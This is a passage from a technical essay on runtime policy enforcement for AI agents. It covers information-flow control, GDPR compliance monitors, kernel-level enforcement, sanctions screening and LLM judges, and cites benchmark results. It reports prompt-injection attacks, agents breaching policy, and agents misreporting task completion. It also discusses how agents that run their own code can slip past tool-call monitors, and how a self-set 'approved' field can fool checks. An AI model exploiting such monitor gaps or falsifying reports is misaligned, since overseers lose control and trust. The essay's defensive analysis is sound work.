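σ ∉ R ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ R for every continuation τ.

His example is a rule that a program must not send anything after it has read a file. A machine with two states can enforce this rule. The machine starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and then rejects every attempt to send. This is a simple version of the bank's barrier, and the machine's state is the yes-or-no entry in the compact state.

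The bank wants to keep all knowledge of the deal from the traders, but a monitor can't enforce exactly that. Whether the agent's question gives anything away depends partly on whether the agent would have asked it without having seen the file. The monitor can't check this because it observes only the execution that took place, not the alternatives. So it has to enforce a stricter rule, such as "no message to the traders after reading a deal file", which also blocks a message about the fire drill. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but that the strictest rule forbids every execution.

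### Information-flow rules

A company can reduce these false blocks by tracking where data has gone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels everything an agent handles. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, the result's label includes only the people who may read both. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The engine then checks a message's recipients against its label, so a message based on the deal file can go only to the advisers on that deal.

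Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record the same kind of dependence in a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from it to every later event that it may have influenced. Their system, FORGE, tests each proposed action with rules in Datalog, a logic language in which ":-" means "if". The bank's barrier would look like this:

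```
FromDeal(e) :- DealFile(e).
FromDeal(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromDeal(d).

Deny(a) :- MessageToTraders(a), FromDeal(a).
```

The second line applies to its own results, so the label follows the data through any number of steps.

This gains little for one agent in one long conversation. A language model may draw on anything in its context, so FORGE treats each output as dependent on every message the model received. After the agent has opened the deal file, everything it writes carries the label, and the verdicts are much the same as those of Schneider's two-state machine. The graph is more useful when the bank splits the work between agents. If one agent reads the deal file and a second, which has received nothing from the first, writes to the traders, the engine can allow the message even though the file was opened first. FIDES gains precision differently: it can store a tool's result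 in a variable that the model passes on without reading, so the label on the model's context does not change.

Both systems performed well against hostile instructions hidden in documents and emails. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. Palumbo and colleagues started from an agent whose software repeated the user's request as a reminder. Adding FORGE's rules cut the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a more conventional information-flow policy, the agent was about as secure but completed only 33.2% of these tasks. The results suggest that how many harmless tasks an agent fails to complete when information is tracked depends heavily on how finely the rules distinguish one flow from another. Because the tasks come from a security benchmark,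 the figures don't predict how many lawful messages a bank would lose.

Costa and colleagues define the guarantee of label tracking as safety plus "explicit secrecy", which covers data the agent passes on directly. The guarantee doesn't cover what a trader might infer from the agent's behaviour, so even the finer rules don't fully achieve the bank's real aim.

### Changing the sequence, and events nobody can stop

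A policy engine normally denies one call and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitors halt the whole system. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker show that monitors that can suppress or insert single actions can enforce every rule that Schneider's monitors can, and others besides. For example, a rule might require each payment to be accompanied by a report, in either order. If the payment comes first, a monitor that can only halt has to stop the system, because the report may never follow. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the payment back and release it when the report arrives.

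All this assumes that the monitor can stop the event that would break the rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) drops that assumption. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that the monitor can only observe. Its main example of the second kind is the passage of time. A change to the sanctions list is also of this kind. The engine can't stop an authority from adding a name, but it can deny the next payment to that person.

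An enforceable rule must therefore pass a simple test. If a history h obeys the rule, and the next event could be one that the monitor can observe but not deny, call it o, then h followed by o must also obey the rule. Otherwise, o could break the rule when the monitor has nothing to deny.

The test gives different results for two rules that look alike. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, in certain cases, to have a company erase their data. Simplified, this creates a ban and a duty: the company must never disclose a person's data after erasing it, and it must erase the data within 30 days of the person's request. The relevant events are request, erase, disclose and day, where "day" marks the passing of midnight. The engine can enforce the ban by denying disclosures, but it can't enforce the duty this way because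 it can't stop midnight from passing.

If a history has obeyed the ban so far, only a disclosure of data that the company has already erased can break the ban. The engine holds every disclosure at the enforcement point, checks for an earlier erasure of that data, and denies the call if it finds one, so the history still obeys the ban. The same reasoning applies to every later event, so the ban holds however long the agent runs. The engine also blocks only disclosures that the ban forbids.

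For the duty, consider the history of a request followed by thirty midnights. It still obeys the duty, because the company can erase the data before the next midnight. Now the thirty-first midnight passes:

request, day³⁰ obeys the duty

request, day³¹ breaks the duty

The duty fails the test because the engine can only observe the deciding event. Earlier denials wouldn't have helped, since a denial blocks an action and the duty requires one. The engine could forbid the agent any other use of the data from day 25, which may limit the harm and will probably get somebody's attention, but the data would still be there on day 31.

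A monitor that can insert actions could call the deletion tool itself on day 29. It would need access to every system that holds the data, and someone would first have to decide whether the request was valid, because the right to erasure has exceptions. The company would then have a scheduled deletion job, which is sensible but no longer checks what the agent proposes.

### C-Trace and four principles of the GDPR

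*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that tests an agent's history against four principles of the GDPR. C-Trace records user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It labels each event with the categories of personal data the event contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and with the purposes the event serves, such as support or marketing. A program extracts the categories from the text. The purposes come from a table that assigns one to each tool, and from any purposes stated in the user's request.

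Each principle becomes a predicate, a condition that is true or false of the history. The examples come from a shopping agent:

| Principle | Condition | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before an event uses personal data for a purpose, the history contains a consent for that purpose, unless the company has marked the purpose as a legitimate interest | A marketing email to a customer who never agreed to marketing |
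| Purpose limitation | Every purpose is one the company has declared | An export of customer data for analytics, which the company never declared |
| Data minimisation | A tool call carries only categories that are necessary for its purposes | A refund that includes the customer's date of birth |
| Erasure | After an erasure for a person, no event discloses that person's identifier | A reply that reads back the address of a customer whose data the company has erased |

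The consent predicate shows how the history enters the test. For an event eᵢ that uses personal data for a purpose p,

p is a legitimate interest, or there is a j < i such that eⱼ is a consent for p.

A consent counts only if it comes from the company's own opt-in form or consent register, so a customer's statement in the chat that they agreed yesterday doesn't count. One earlier consent satisfies the predicate permanently, because the formula doesn't test whether the customer has since withdrawn it. The GDPR allows withdrawal at any time, so C-Trace would miss marketing emails sent after a withdrawal unless the company added that condition.

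The company makes the judgements beforehand, as it does with the recorded approvals for emotion recognition. Here it decides which purposes count as legitimate interests and which data each purpose needs. The erasure predicate is the ban on later disclosure derived above. C-Trace doesn't test the duty to erase; in the experiments, the software behind the agent deletes the data when a customer makes a clear request.

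The monitor forwards each event, blocks it, or removes the unnecessary data and tests it again. Blocked events go into an audit log but not into the history that later checks use. Kahani and colleagues wrote the same rules in Python for the live monitor, in Rego for auditors, and in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The Python and temporal-logic versions agreed on all 400 histories in one comparison, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 in another. This is good evidence against coding errors, but any misreading of the GDPR would appear in all three versions.

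The experiment used four agents, one each for a shop, an airline, a clinic and account opening at a bank, all running on the same small model, gpt-4o-mini. Kahani and colleagues set them to carry out requests without refusing, so that any protection would come from the monitor. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke a breach (100 for each principle) and 100 harmless ones. In half of the harmless dialogues, the customer volunteered sensitive data, which made those dialogues look suspicious.

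Without a monitor, the shop and bank agents breached the consent rule in all 100 of the dialogues aimed at it, the airline agent in 68 and the clinic agent in 50. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in text, hardly helped with consent. The shop agent still breached the rule in 98 of 100 dialogues, because an email address looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed to marketing. Presidio did cut the shop agent's data minimisation breaches from 90 to 15. A simple keyword filter stopped all four agents' data minimisation breaches, but it also blocked nearly all the bank's harmless dialogues, because customers must prove their identity to open an account.

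C-Trace missed no violations and blocked no harmless dialogue, as long as its data labels were exact. The check took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event.

### Where the 0% comes from

A separate program, the oracle, decided whether each attempt had succeeded. For consent, the oracle searches the accepted history for a marketing call with no earlier consent to marketing, and the monitor blocks every such call. When the labels are exact, both programs apply equivalent tests to the same facts, so the oracle can't find such a call in the accepted history. Kahani and colleagues write that the 0% holds "by construction" and call it a check of the predicate logic under ideal conditions. It shows that the code does what the predicates require, but it would have been the same if the predicates and the oracle were based on the same misreading of the GDPR.

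The absence of false blocks is also weaker evidence for erasure than for the other principles, because none of the harmless dialogues contained an erasure that could have triggered the erasure predicate. As written, the predicate would block a polite confirmation that repeated the customer's email address.

The more informative test damaged the labels. In one set of runs, Kahani and colleagues deleted each data category from the monitor's view with a fixed probability and counted missed violations, using only dialogues in which the unmonitored agent had really committed the breach. In another, they added wrong categories and counted false blocks. The ranges below run from the best to the worst of the four agents:

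| Error rate in the labels | Missed: consent | Missed: purpose | Missed: minimisation | Missed: erasure | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

Purpose limitation stays at 0% because the experiment never corrupted the purpose labels. The consent and minimisation predicates also rely on those labels, so the experiment didn't test what happens when, for example, a marketing email is labelled as support and therefore needs no marketing consent. Kahani and colleagues call an error rate of 10% realistic, but they used a simple pattern-matching program in place of a production classifier. The experiment also spread its errors at random, whereas real errors tend to cluster. For example, a classifier that can't recognise Polish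 addresses will miss nearly all of them.

Switching off one predicate at a time showed that the four overlap. Without the consent predicate, the shop and bank agents again breached consent in every dialogue that targeted it, but the clinic agent still had no breaches because another predicate blocked the attempts. Without the purpose limitation predicate, no more than 19% of the relevant attempts succeeded against any agent, because the consent predicate usually blocked the same event first.

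Kahani and colleagues also tested their reading of the law by giving gpt-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles, without the predicates, and asking it to label transcripts of the unmonitored agents. The model agreed with 88% of the 251 violations that the oracle had counted: 100% for erasure, 99% for minimisation, 91% for purpose limitation and 71% for consent. Kahani and colleagues attributed the disagreement over consent to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to use a support channel for another purpose.

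Either C-Trace's consent predicate blocks lawful messages or the model is a poor judge of the law, which is quite possible for a small model of the same type as the one that drove the agents. Better data labels wouldn't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what the law requires. The 71% also covers only cases the oracle had already counted as violations, so it doesn't measure how many breaches of consent the oracle missed.

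### Complete mediation

Every guarantee in this field depends on complete mediation, the condition that every action with outside effects passes the enforcement point. Palumbo and colleagues state it as one of two conditions for FORGE's guarantee. The other is faithful observation, meaning that the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. C-Trace's damaged labels are an example of unfaithful observation. Zhang and colleagues assume complete mediation in their model of the attacker. Kaptein and colleagues treat it as an unproven architectural assumption and warn that it may fail for agents that can write and run their own code.

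Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters for coding agents. Such an agent often uses a tool to start a program. A check on the tool call happens before the program opens files, starts other programs or connects to a network, so it can't observe those operations. ActPlane therefore places its enforcement point in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles these operations for every program. It also carries labels from one program or file to the next, so it can enforce rules about sequences of actions.

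To compare the two approaches, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and recorded an agent in five runs for each, two that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three systems that work at the level of tool calls (a language-model filter, pattern matching and FIDES) detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems performed about equally well when the forbidden act was itself a tool call. The tool-call systems did worse than ActPlane when the act took place inside a program that a tool had started, and they detected almost none of the violations in the least visible runs.

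Most of ActPlane's mistakes came from its rules, which a language model had translated from ordinary English. Overly broad translations caused 17 of the 18 cases in which ActPlane wrongly interfered with a run that obeyed its rule. After one round of corrections to the rules that had missed violations, the detection rate rose to 94.7%. When the denial message included the rule the agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error. ActPlane increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4%.

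Kernel-level checks also miss some unsafe behavior. On 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Its "block" rules deny an operation before it happens, but its "kill" rules end the program afterwards, which is too late if the company breaches the prohibition as soon as the operation succeeds.

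Moving the enforcement point also changes which facts a rule can use. The gateway in front of the payment tool receives the payee and the amount, so it can apply a sanctions rule. The kernel can detect that a program has connected to the bank's server, but ActPlane doesn't read file contents, and the connection doesn't show whether the payee is on a sanctions list. Neither enforcement point is enough if the agent can both call tools and run its own programs. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution for high-risk uses or confining it to a controlled environment. For payments, the company can also store the bank credentials only in the gateway. The bank will then reject payment orders from any other program, and an auditor can verify this by checking where the credentials are stored.

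## Facts the engine does not have

A gateway that holds every payment still can't apply a sanctions rule properly unless it can find out who owns the payee. Such context, meaning facts beyond the tool call itself, decides many verdicts, and moving the enforcement point doesn't supply it. Sometimes software can fetch the missing fact from a record, which is a lookup. Otherwise, somebody in a position to know may vouch for it in a recorded statement, which is an attestation. Missing context comes in five kinds:

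| Missing context | Lookup or attestation? | Who vouches for it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts held in outside records, such as who owns a payee | Lookup | Whoever keeps the record, often relying on what the owners declared | Shares change hands, or an owner joins the sanctions list |
| States of mind and consent | Attestation for consent and for a stated purpose; neither for what somebody really intends | The person who consents or states the purpose | The person withdraws consent or changes plans |
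| Effects that come after the action | Neither; at most a promise | The recipient, for the promise | The recipient breaks the promise |
| Facts divided among several agents or firms | Lookup inside one company; attestation between companies | Each firm, for its own part | One firm changes its system without telling the others |
| Facts supplied only by the agent | Neither, unless software can compare the claim with an independent source | Nobody | The claim may be wrong from the start |

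### A payee owned by two listed persons

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of sanctioned persons. Their property is "blocked", or frozen, and people and companies under US jurisdiction generally may not deal with them. Suppose that Harbour Parts Ltd, the supplier in the payment example, is not on the list, but two listed persons, A and B, each own 30% of it, and an unlisted investor owns the other 40%.

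Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is blocked if one or more blocked persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on the list. Blocked persons A and B each own less than 50% of Harbour Parts Ltd but 60% together, so the company is blocked. A check that only looks for the company's name on the list finds no match and allows the payment, while a check that adds the two holdings denies it. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, OFAC did not combine the holdings of different blocked persons before August 2014, so an ownership check would then have allowed the payment too.

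Indirect holdings need more care. As OFAC explains in its published answers to common questions, a holding through an intermediate company counts only if blocked persons own at least half of that company. A screening program can therefore build up the set of blocked persons and companies in steps:

B₀ = the listed persons

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {e : the members of Bₖ together own at least 50% of e}

It repeats the second line until no further company joins the set. A programmer might be tempted to multiply the percentages along each chain of ownership instead, but this shortcut can give the wrong answer in either direction:

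| Who owns the payee | Name check | Share found by multiplying | Ownership check under OFAC's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B own 30% each | Allow | 60% | Deny |
| A owns 30% and B owns 19% | Allow | 49% | Allow, with caution |
| A owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the payee | Allow | 25% | Deny |
| A owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 80% of the payee; A owns the other 20% directly | Allow | 52% | Allow, with caution |

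In the last row, the holding company isn't blocked, so only A's direct 20% counts. "With caution" reflects OFAC's advice about companies in which blocked persons hold a significant minority stake or which they control by other means. OFAC may list such a company later, and paying it may mean dealing indirectly with the blocked person.

The coded sanctions rule needn't change. The screening program marks Harbour Parts as "listed" in the supplier register, and the engine denies the payment. The ownership percentages are harder to get. OFAC publishes no separate list of companies that are blocked through their owners, as FinIntegrity notes in its guide to the rule, so each company has to work this out for itself. The answer can change overnight if B owns 19% and buys one more percentage point, bringing the combined share to exactly 50%. It may also change without a trade if OFAC lists the unlisted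 investor. Nightly rescreening will catch a new listing quickly because the list is public, but it will catch the share purchase only after somebody updates the ownership record.

### When the ownership record is accurate but misleading

Now suppose B gave the 30% stake to a nephew shortly before OFAC listed B. The share register correctly names the nephew, the blocked share is 30%, and the ownership check allows the payment. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that B may still have an interest in such property. Its warning signs include a price below market value, a transfer to a relative or close to the date of listing, and evasive answers. No sign or combination of signs is decisive, and OFAC wants companies to consider the totality of the circumstances. In one of the guidance's examples, a sanctioned oligarch transferred his private jet to a trust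 for his wife and kept flying in it.

Mistakes here can be expensive. In June 2025, OFAC imposed a penalty of almost $216 million on GVA Capital, a California venture capital firm. The firm had managed a sanctioned oligarch's investment through a nephew it knew to be his proxy, and had failed to comply with a subpoena.

The law firm Davis Polk argues that the advisory is hard to reconcile with the 50 percent rule, which companies had long treated as a clear cutoff based on ownership alone. It also objects that OFAC doesn't show how a company could clear a warning sign that has an innocent explanation, such as a trust for one's children. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) interprets the advisory as a signal not to rely too heavily on formal ownership. OFAC says the document is explanatory and lacks the force of law. A coded 50 percent test is still worth running because it catches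 the original Harbour Parts case. But when there are warning signs, its "allow" doesn't establish that the payment is lawful.

Another American agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed the missing fact in the rule itself. Under its export-control rule on affiliates of listed companies, an exporter who knows that a party has a listed owner but can't determine the percentage needs a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. An engine could apply this directly by denying the export when it finds a listed owner but no percentage and no licence. However, the rule isn't in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged its suspension until 10 January 2027.

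### PhantomPolicy

Often the company already has the fact that determines whether an action is allowed, but it is stored in a system the agent doesn't consult. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a benchmark that tests how agents act in this situation. It simulates an office with 30 contacts, 40 documents, 3 projects and 4 groups. Its rules are company policies, but legal prohibitions can depend on the same kinds of record.

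In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". Only HR staff and managers may read the sheet, which includes guidance on pay. HR has left it in the folder temporarily, and nothing the agent receives shows that it is restricted.

Wu and Gong hid the policy facts the same way throughout. They kept the word "confidential" out of file names, left the status field out of contact records and avoided folder paths that hinted at sensitive content. They also gave three contacts the name John Chen, one of them an outside lawyer the company no longer uses. In other cases, the user asks the agent to send internal legal strategy to the supplier it concerns, or to delete an email thread related to an ongoing legal matter.

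The benchmark has 60 risky cases in eight categories and 60 harmless ones built from similar actions. Wu and Gong ran five models on every case: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Human reviewers labelled all 600 runs. Each model broke policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. Each also broke it in 2 to 8 of the harmless cases, by doing something the case designers hadn't expected.

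These figures don't estimate how often agents break rules in real offices. Wu and Gong designed the risky cases so that carrying out the request would break a policy, and their prompt told the models to be proactive and skip unnecessary questions. They acknowledge that the prompt probably increased the number of violations.

In a second set of runs, Wu and Gong added general policy rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts needed to apply them. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 to 122 out of 300. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest, 15 out of 60, while GPT-5.4 nano still broke policy in 51. A model that can't tell that the Team Reference Sheet is restricted can't apply the rule to it, so the improvement probably came from general caution. Wu and Gong don't report how many harmless requests the models refused or left unfinished, so the effect of this caution on harmless work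 is unknown.

Wu and Gong also tried a simple filter that searches outgoing content for sums of money and words such as "salary". It caught 40% of the violations in the original runs, with few false blocks. They note that it is much cruder than commercial products for preventing data leaks.

### Sentinel

Their remedy, Sentinel, is a policy engine with access to the company's records, which it stores as a graph of people, documents, projects and groups. When the agent proposes a tool call, Sentinel adds the call's direct effects to a temporary copy of the graph. Sharing the onboarding folder adds three arrows, one from each file to David Liu. Sentinel then checks the copy against seven conditions, one of which is that HR documents may go only to people with an HR role. The arrow from the Team Reference Sheet violates this condition, so Sentinel blocks the call. For less serious violations,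 or when the graph is incomplete, Sentinel is meant to return "clarify", its version of an undecided verdict.

Wu and Gong gave Sentinel a complete graph and tested it on recordings of the original runs. Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations (88%) and wrongly blocked 5 harmless runs. For 10 of the 37 violations it didn't block, it returned "clarify", which would have paused the action until a human answered. Because the test used recordings, it doesn't show what an agent would have tried after a denial. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether "clarify" on a harmless action counts as an error, so the number of unnecessary interruptions is unclear.

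The 88% combines two very different results. In the cases designed as violations, Sentinel caught 262 of 286. In the cases designed to be harmless, the models still committed 18 violations, and Sentinel caught 5. Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the conditions, and the case categories closely match the conditions. The second group, though small, is therefore probably a better guide to how such an engine would handle violations nobody anticipated, even with all the records it needs.

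Wu and Gong then removed contacts and documents from the graph at random, in 50 trials at each level:

| Records left in the graph | Violations caught, on average | Range over 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% | 65–100% |
| 70% | 69% | 45–93% |
| 50% | 52% | 28–78% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

The figures start at 100% instead of 88%, apparently because this experiment scored only the designed violations. Some records mattered far more than others. Removing the best-connected outside contact reduced the share of violations caught by 23 percentage points, while 8 of the 26 critical records made no difference when removed one at a time.

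Sentinel produced no false blocks at any level, but this is only partly reassuring because it suggests that Sentinel usually let an action through when a record was missing. Wu and Gong define "clarify" for this situation, but their conclusion lists returning it for absent records as an open problem.

They express the general point as a limit. Let V be the set of possible violations, F(v) the facts needed to detect a violation v, and W the facts in the engine's records. Then

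coverage = |{v ∈ V : F(v) ⊆ W}| / |V|

and the share of violations the engine catches can't exceed the coverage. This holds for an engine that allows an action when it lacks a fact. An engine that fails closed could stop those violations too, along with every lawful action for which the same fact is missing.

### Consent, purpose and knowledge

Consent is well suited to attestation because the person concerned can give it directly and the company can store the answer. The stored answer shows that somebody agreed to a certain use on a certain day, but not whether they felt free to refuse, which is seriously in doubt when an employer asks an employee. A withdrawal also has to reach the engine before the next tool call. If the marketing department records withdrawals in its own system and copies them to the engine each night, the engine may rely on withdrawn consent for most of a day.

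The purpose of a payment is harder to check. If a sanctions licence covers only legal fees, the engine can require an employee to state that a payment is for legal fees, but that employee usually wants the payment to go through. A second employee's approval helps only if that employee reads the invoice.

A rule can't always omit purpose the way the sanctions rule omits "knowingly". Whether a consultant's fee is lawful or a bribe can depend on what the payer expects in return, so a bribery rule that ignored purpose would block every payment to a consultant.

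When an authority decides whether to punish a breach, it also considers what people in the company, rather than the agent, knew. In December 2025, OFAC reached a settlement with IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago. According to OFAC, the firm's leaders knew that a sanctioned oligarch was the source of certain funds and had reason to know that he made the investment decisions. An engine could have used those facts only if one of the leaders had recorded them. A screening report can also give the company knowledge it can't disclaim, even if the company had set the engine to record denials without blocking anything.

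### Effects that come later

Sentinel's temporary graph predicts who will have a document after the agent shares it, but not what that person will do with it. Exporters face the same problem and often ask the buyer to sign a statement that the goods will stay in a certain country. The engine can check that the signed statement exists, but it can't check whether the buyer will keep that promise.

The engine may also lack information about the effects of earlier actions. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) examines what should happen when a tool returns an ambiguous response and the agent retries through another supplier. Suppose a sanctions licence covers a total of 20,000 euros, and the engine has allowed a payment of 18,400. The payment service doesn't respond, so the agent proposes the same payment through a second service. The second payment is within the licence only if the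 first did not go through. If both go through, the payee receives 36,800 euros, which exceeds the limit.

A lookup at the bank can settle this, though perhaps only after some hours. The company can also attach a retry key, a unique number that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* recommends that the company's own software control these keys, so that the agent can't invent a new one. But if the retry goes to a different service, the key prevents a double payment only if that service can tell that the first has already used it. Failures at third parties are common enough to plan for. The paper cites European financial supervisors, who attributed to them 29% of the 3,383 major IT incidents counted in 2025.

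### Tools chosen during a task

Within one company, the engine can combine facts from several agents in a shared record. Between companies, it has no right of access to the other company's systems and depends on what that company discloses. This is most difficult when the agent itself chooses the other company.

Suppose an agent has to turn a recording of a staff meeting into minutes. It finds a transcription service in a public registry and sends it the file. The service returns the text and a stress score for each speaker, inferred from the voice. That may breach the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The service's operator knew about the scores, but the policy engine had only the service's name, its web address and a description the operator had written.

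The AI Act deals with such gaps mainly through contracts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its third-party suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access needed for compliance. The provider can't have such an agreement with a supplier that the agent first finds in the middle of a task. Once the system is on the market, Article 72(2) requires the provider to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, but the Act gives the provider no way to make an unknown tool operator cooperate. Recital 88 only encourages suppliers to help. Nannini and colleagues add that most tool operators provide neither an AI system nor a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, so they fall almost entirely outside its categories.

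These contractual and monitoring duties concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed their application since the paper appeared in April 2026. An agent that writes minutes may not be high-risk, but the bans in Article 5 still apply to it. The company can therefore breach the prohibition without having had a right to the facts it needed to foresee the breach.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) traces the difficulty to the Act's assumption of a fixed intended purpose and a clear separation between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. It argues that this separation breaks down when an agent combines several systems. The argument is stronger for the provider's duties than for the bans, because a company whose agent analyses employees' voices is using the system regardless of who built it.

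Nannini and colleagues also show why testing in advance doesn't help much. An agent that can choose among k tools at each of n steps has up to kⁿ possible paths, so 20 tools and 5 steps allow up to 3.2 million. A policy engine checks only the path the agent takes, but it still needs facts about each tool on that path. Staff can gather those facts by examining 20 known tools, but they can't examine every service in an open registry.

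A simple solution is to deny by default. The engine denies a call to a tool that the agent has just discovered because no permit rule covers it. The agent can propose the tool to staff, who examine it, make an agreement with the operator and add a permit rule. The operator then vouches for what the tool does. This attestation may no longer be accurate if the operator changes the service behind the same address, so the approval should name a version and have an expiry date. The company must also avoid a general permit for something like "send a web request", which would cover every service on the internet. The drawback is delay, since the agent may have to leave the minutes until somebody has reviewed the service.

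### Facts that come only from the agent

The least reliable context is a claim that only the agent makes. Suppose a rule requires a manager's approval for a payment, and the agent sets a field called "approved" to "true". Checking that field tells the engine only what the agent wrote. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing a task although the state of the system contradicted this. A history built from the agent's reports would contain such errors. The enforcement point should therefore record the calls and results itself, and the engine should look up the approval in the system where managers give it.

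The results that tools return may also be wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyses agents, models and tools as parties that make promises to one another, and makes the agent responsible for accepting or rejecting what its tools return, even if it is false. That is a sensible principle for designing software, but a program can't pay a fine, so in practice the responsibility falls on the company that runs the agent. The company can reject a false result only if it has something to check the result against, such as a bank statement that contradicts the tool's message about a payment.

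Some claims can't be checked against an independent source. If the agent chooses a supplier and explains that the others were too slow, there may be no record confirming that this was the reason. A rule that depends on the agent's reasons then tests only the explanation the agent gave.

### Whether more data would help

Wu and Gong argue that the data the engine is missing already exist in staff directories, document systems and access logs, and that connecting them to the engine is a task for engineers, not researchers. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call acquiring this knowledge the hard problem. Both claims can be true if they apply to different records. The staff directory shows whether a colleague has left, but no system inside the company is likely to show on whose behalf a supplier's shareholder is acting.

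Connecting more records also brings in their mistakes. If the share register and the sanctions list spell B's name differently, the screening program may match only A, count 30% instead of 60%, and allow the payment. C-Trace also missed more violations as errors in its data labels increased.

More data also costs money, and Davis Polk expects OFAC's advisory to increase compliance costs. Wu and Gong suggest starting with the best-connected people and documents, because leaving them out does the most damage. This makes sense for an office where employees break rules by accident, but it works less well against sanctions evasion, since somebody who wants to hide an interest will probably choose an obscure company with few connections.

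Data protection law also limits what a company may collect. A company checking all its suppliers for sham transfers would need to identify the spouses, children and business associates of each supplier's shareholders. Few of these people have anything to do with sanctions, so collecting data on all of them would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. Nannini and colleagues raise the same concern about detailed logs of an agent's decisions, which could become a surveillance system that breaches the GDPR.

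A company can limit the intrusion by collecting data in stages. OFAC recommends looking for warning signs when information indicates that a blocked person used to have an interest in the property. The engine could therefore check every payee's name and ownership, and staff could look into family connections only for the few payees with a blocked person in their ownership history. These checks would still miss a blocked person who had used a proxy from the beginning and never appeared in any register.

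## Language models as judges of vague rules

A policy engine can't apply a rule if no code can test its words, even when the engine has every relevant fact. Suppose a company's agent writes sales messages, and the law forbids manipulative ones. The engine has the full text of each message, but no coded condition reliably separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Some companies use a language model as a judge for such rules. The model receives the rule in ordinary language and decides whether a proposed action breaks it. Databricks, a data-platform company, tells its customers to use fixed code for precise, repeatable rules, and a judge for checks of intent, topic or tone that no exact rule captures.

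### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a judge of this kind, in preview, under the name semantic governance policies. AgentCore's gateway tests a call on its way from the agent to the tool. Google's gateway acts one step earlier, on the reply that the agent's model sends back to the agent. Google Cloud's *Overview* describes the process:

1. The agent sends its model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a proposed tool call.
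2. The gateway intercepts the reply and uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply to it.
3. The gateway sends the policy engine the proposed call, the rules and the conversation so far, including the user's request. The engine also takes the tool descriptions into account.
4. A language model in the engine compares the call with the rules and the request, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a short reason.
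5. If the verdict is allow, the agent receives the reply unchanged. If it is deny, the agent receives a denial message in place of the call.

The engine doesn't translate the rule into a policy language first. It also has no "undecided" verdict, so the judge has to allow or deny even the cases it can't settle.

The judge checks whether a call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the company's written rules. A call has to pass both checks, though an administrator can switch off the first. That first check can stop an agent that somebody has tricked, but it doesn't enforce a legal prohibition against a user who asks for something illegal.

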